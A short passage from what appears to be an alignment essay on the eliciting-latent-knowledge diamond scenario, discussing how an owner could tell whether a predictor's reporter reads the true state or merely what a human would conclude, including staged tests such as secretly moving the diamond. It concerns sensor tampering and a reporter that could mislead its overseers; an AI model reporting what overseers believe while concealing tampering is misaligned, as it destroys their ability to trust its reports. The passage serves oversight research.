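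Treating accurate prediction as the goal is more useful, and the owner can do so without deciding whether the predictor wants anything. If disturbing a state makes the forecasts worse, the predictor was relying on that state. This test would find the state that reflects the tampering, but it would also find the state that reflects the guard's opinion, and the owner could not tell from it which was which.

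To tell them apart, the owner has to give the predictor a new task, as Vafa and colleagues did. The reporter's job is a task of this kind, but its weakness is that people supply the answers. The owner could reduce this weakness with tests whose answers don't depend on people judging the video, such as secretly moving the diamond and checking whether the reporter's answer changes. But this covers only the kinds of tampering the owner can think of and stage. For the others, the owner would have to trust that the reporter was still reading the same state.
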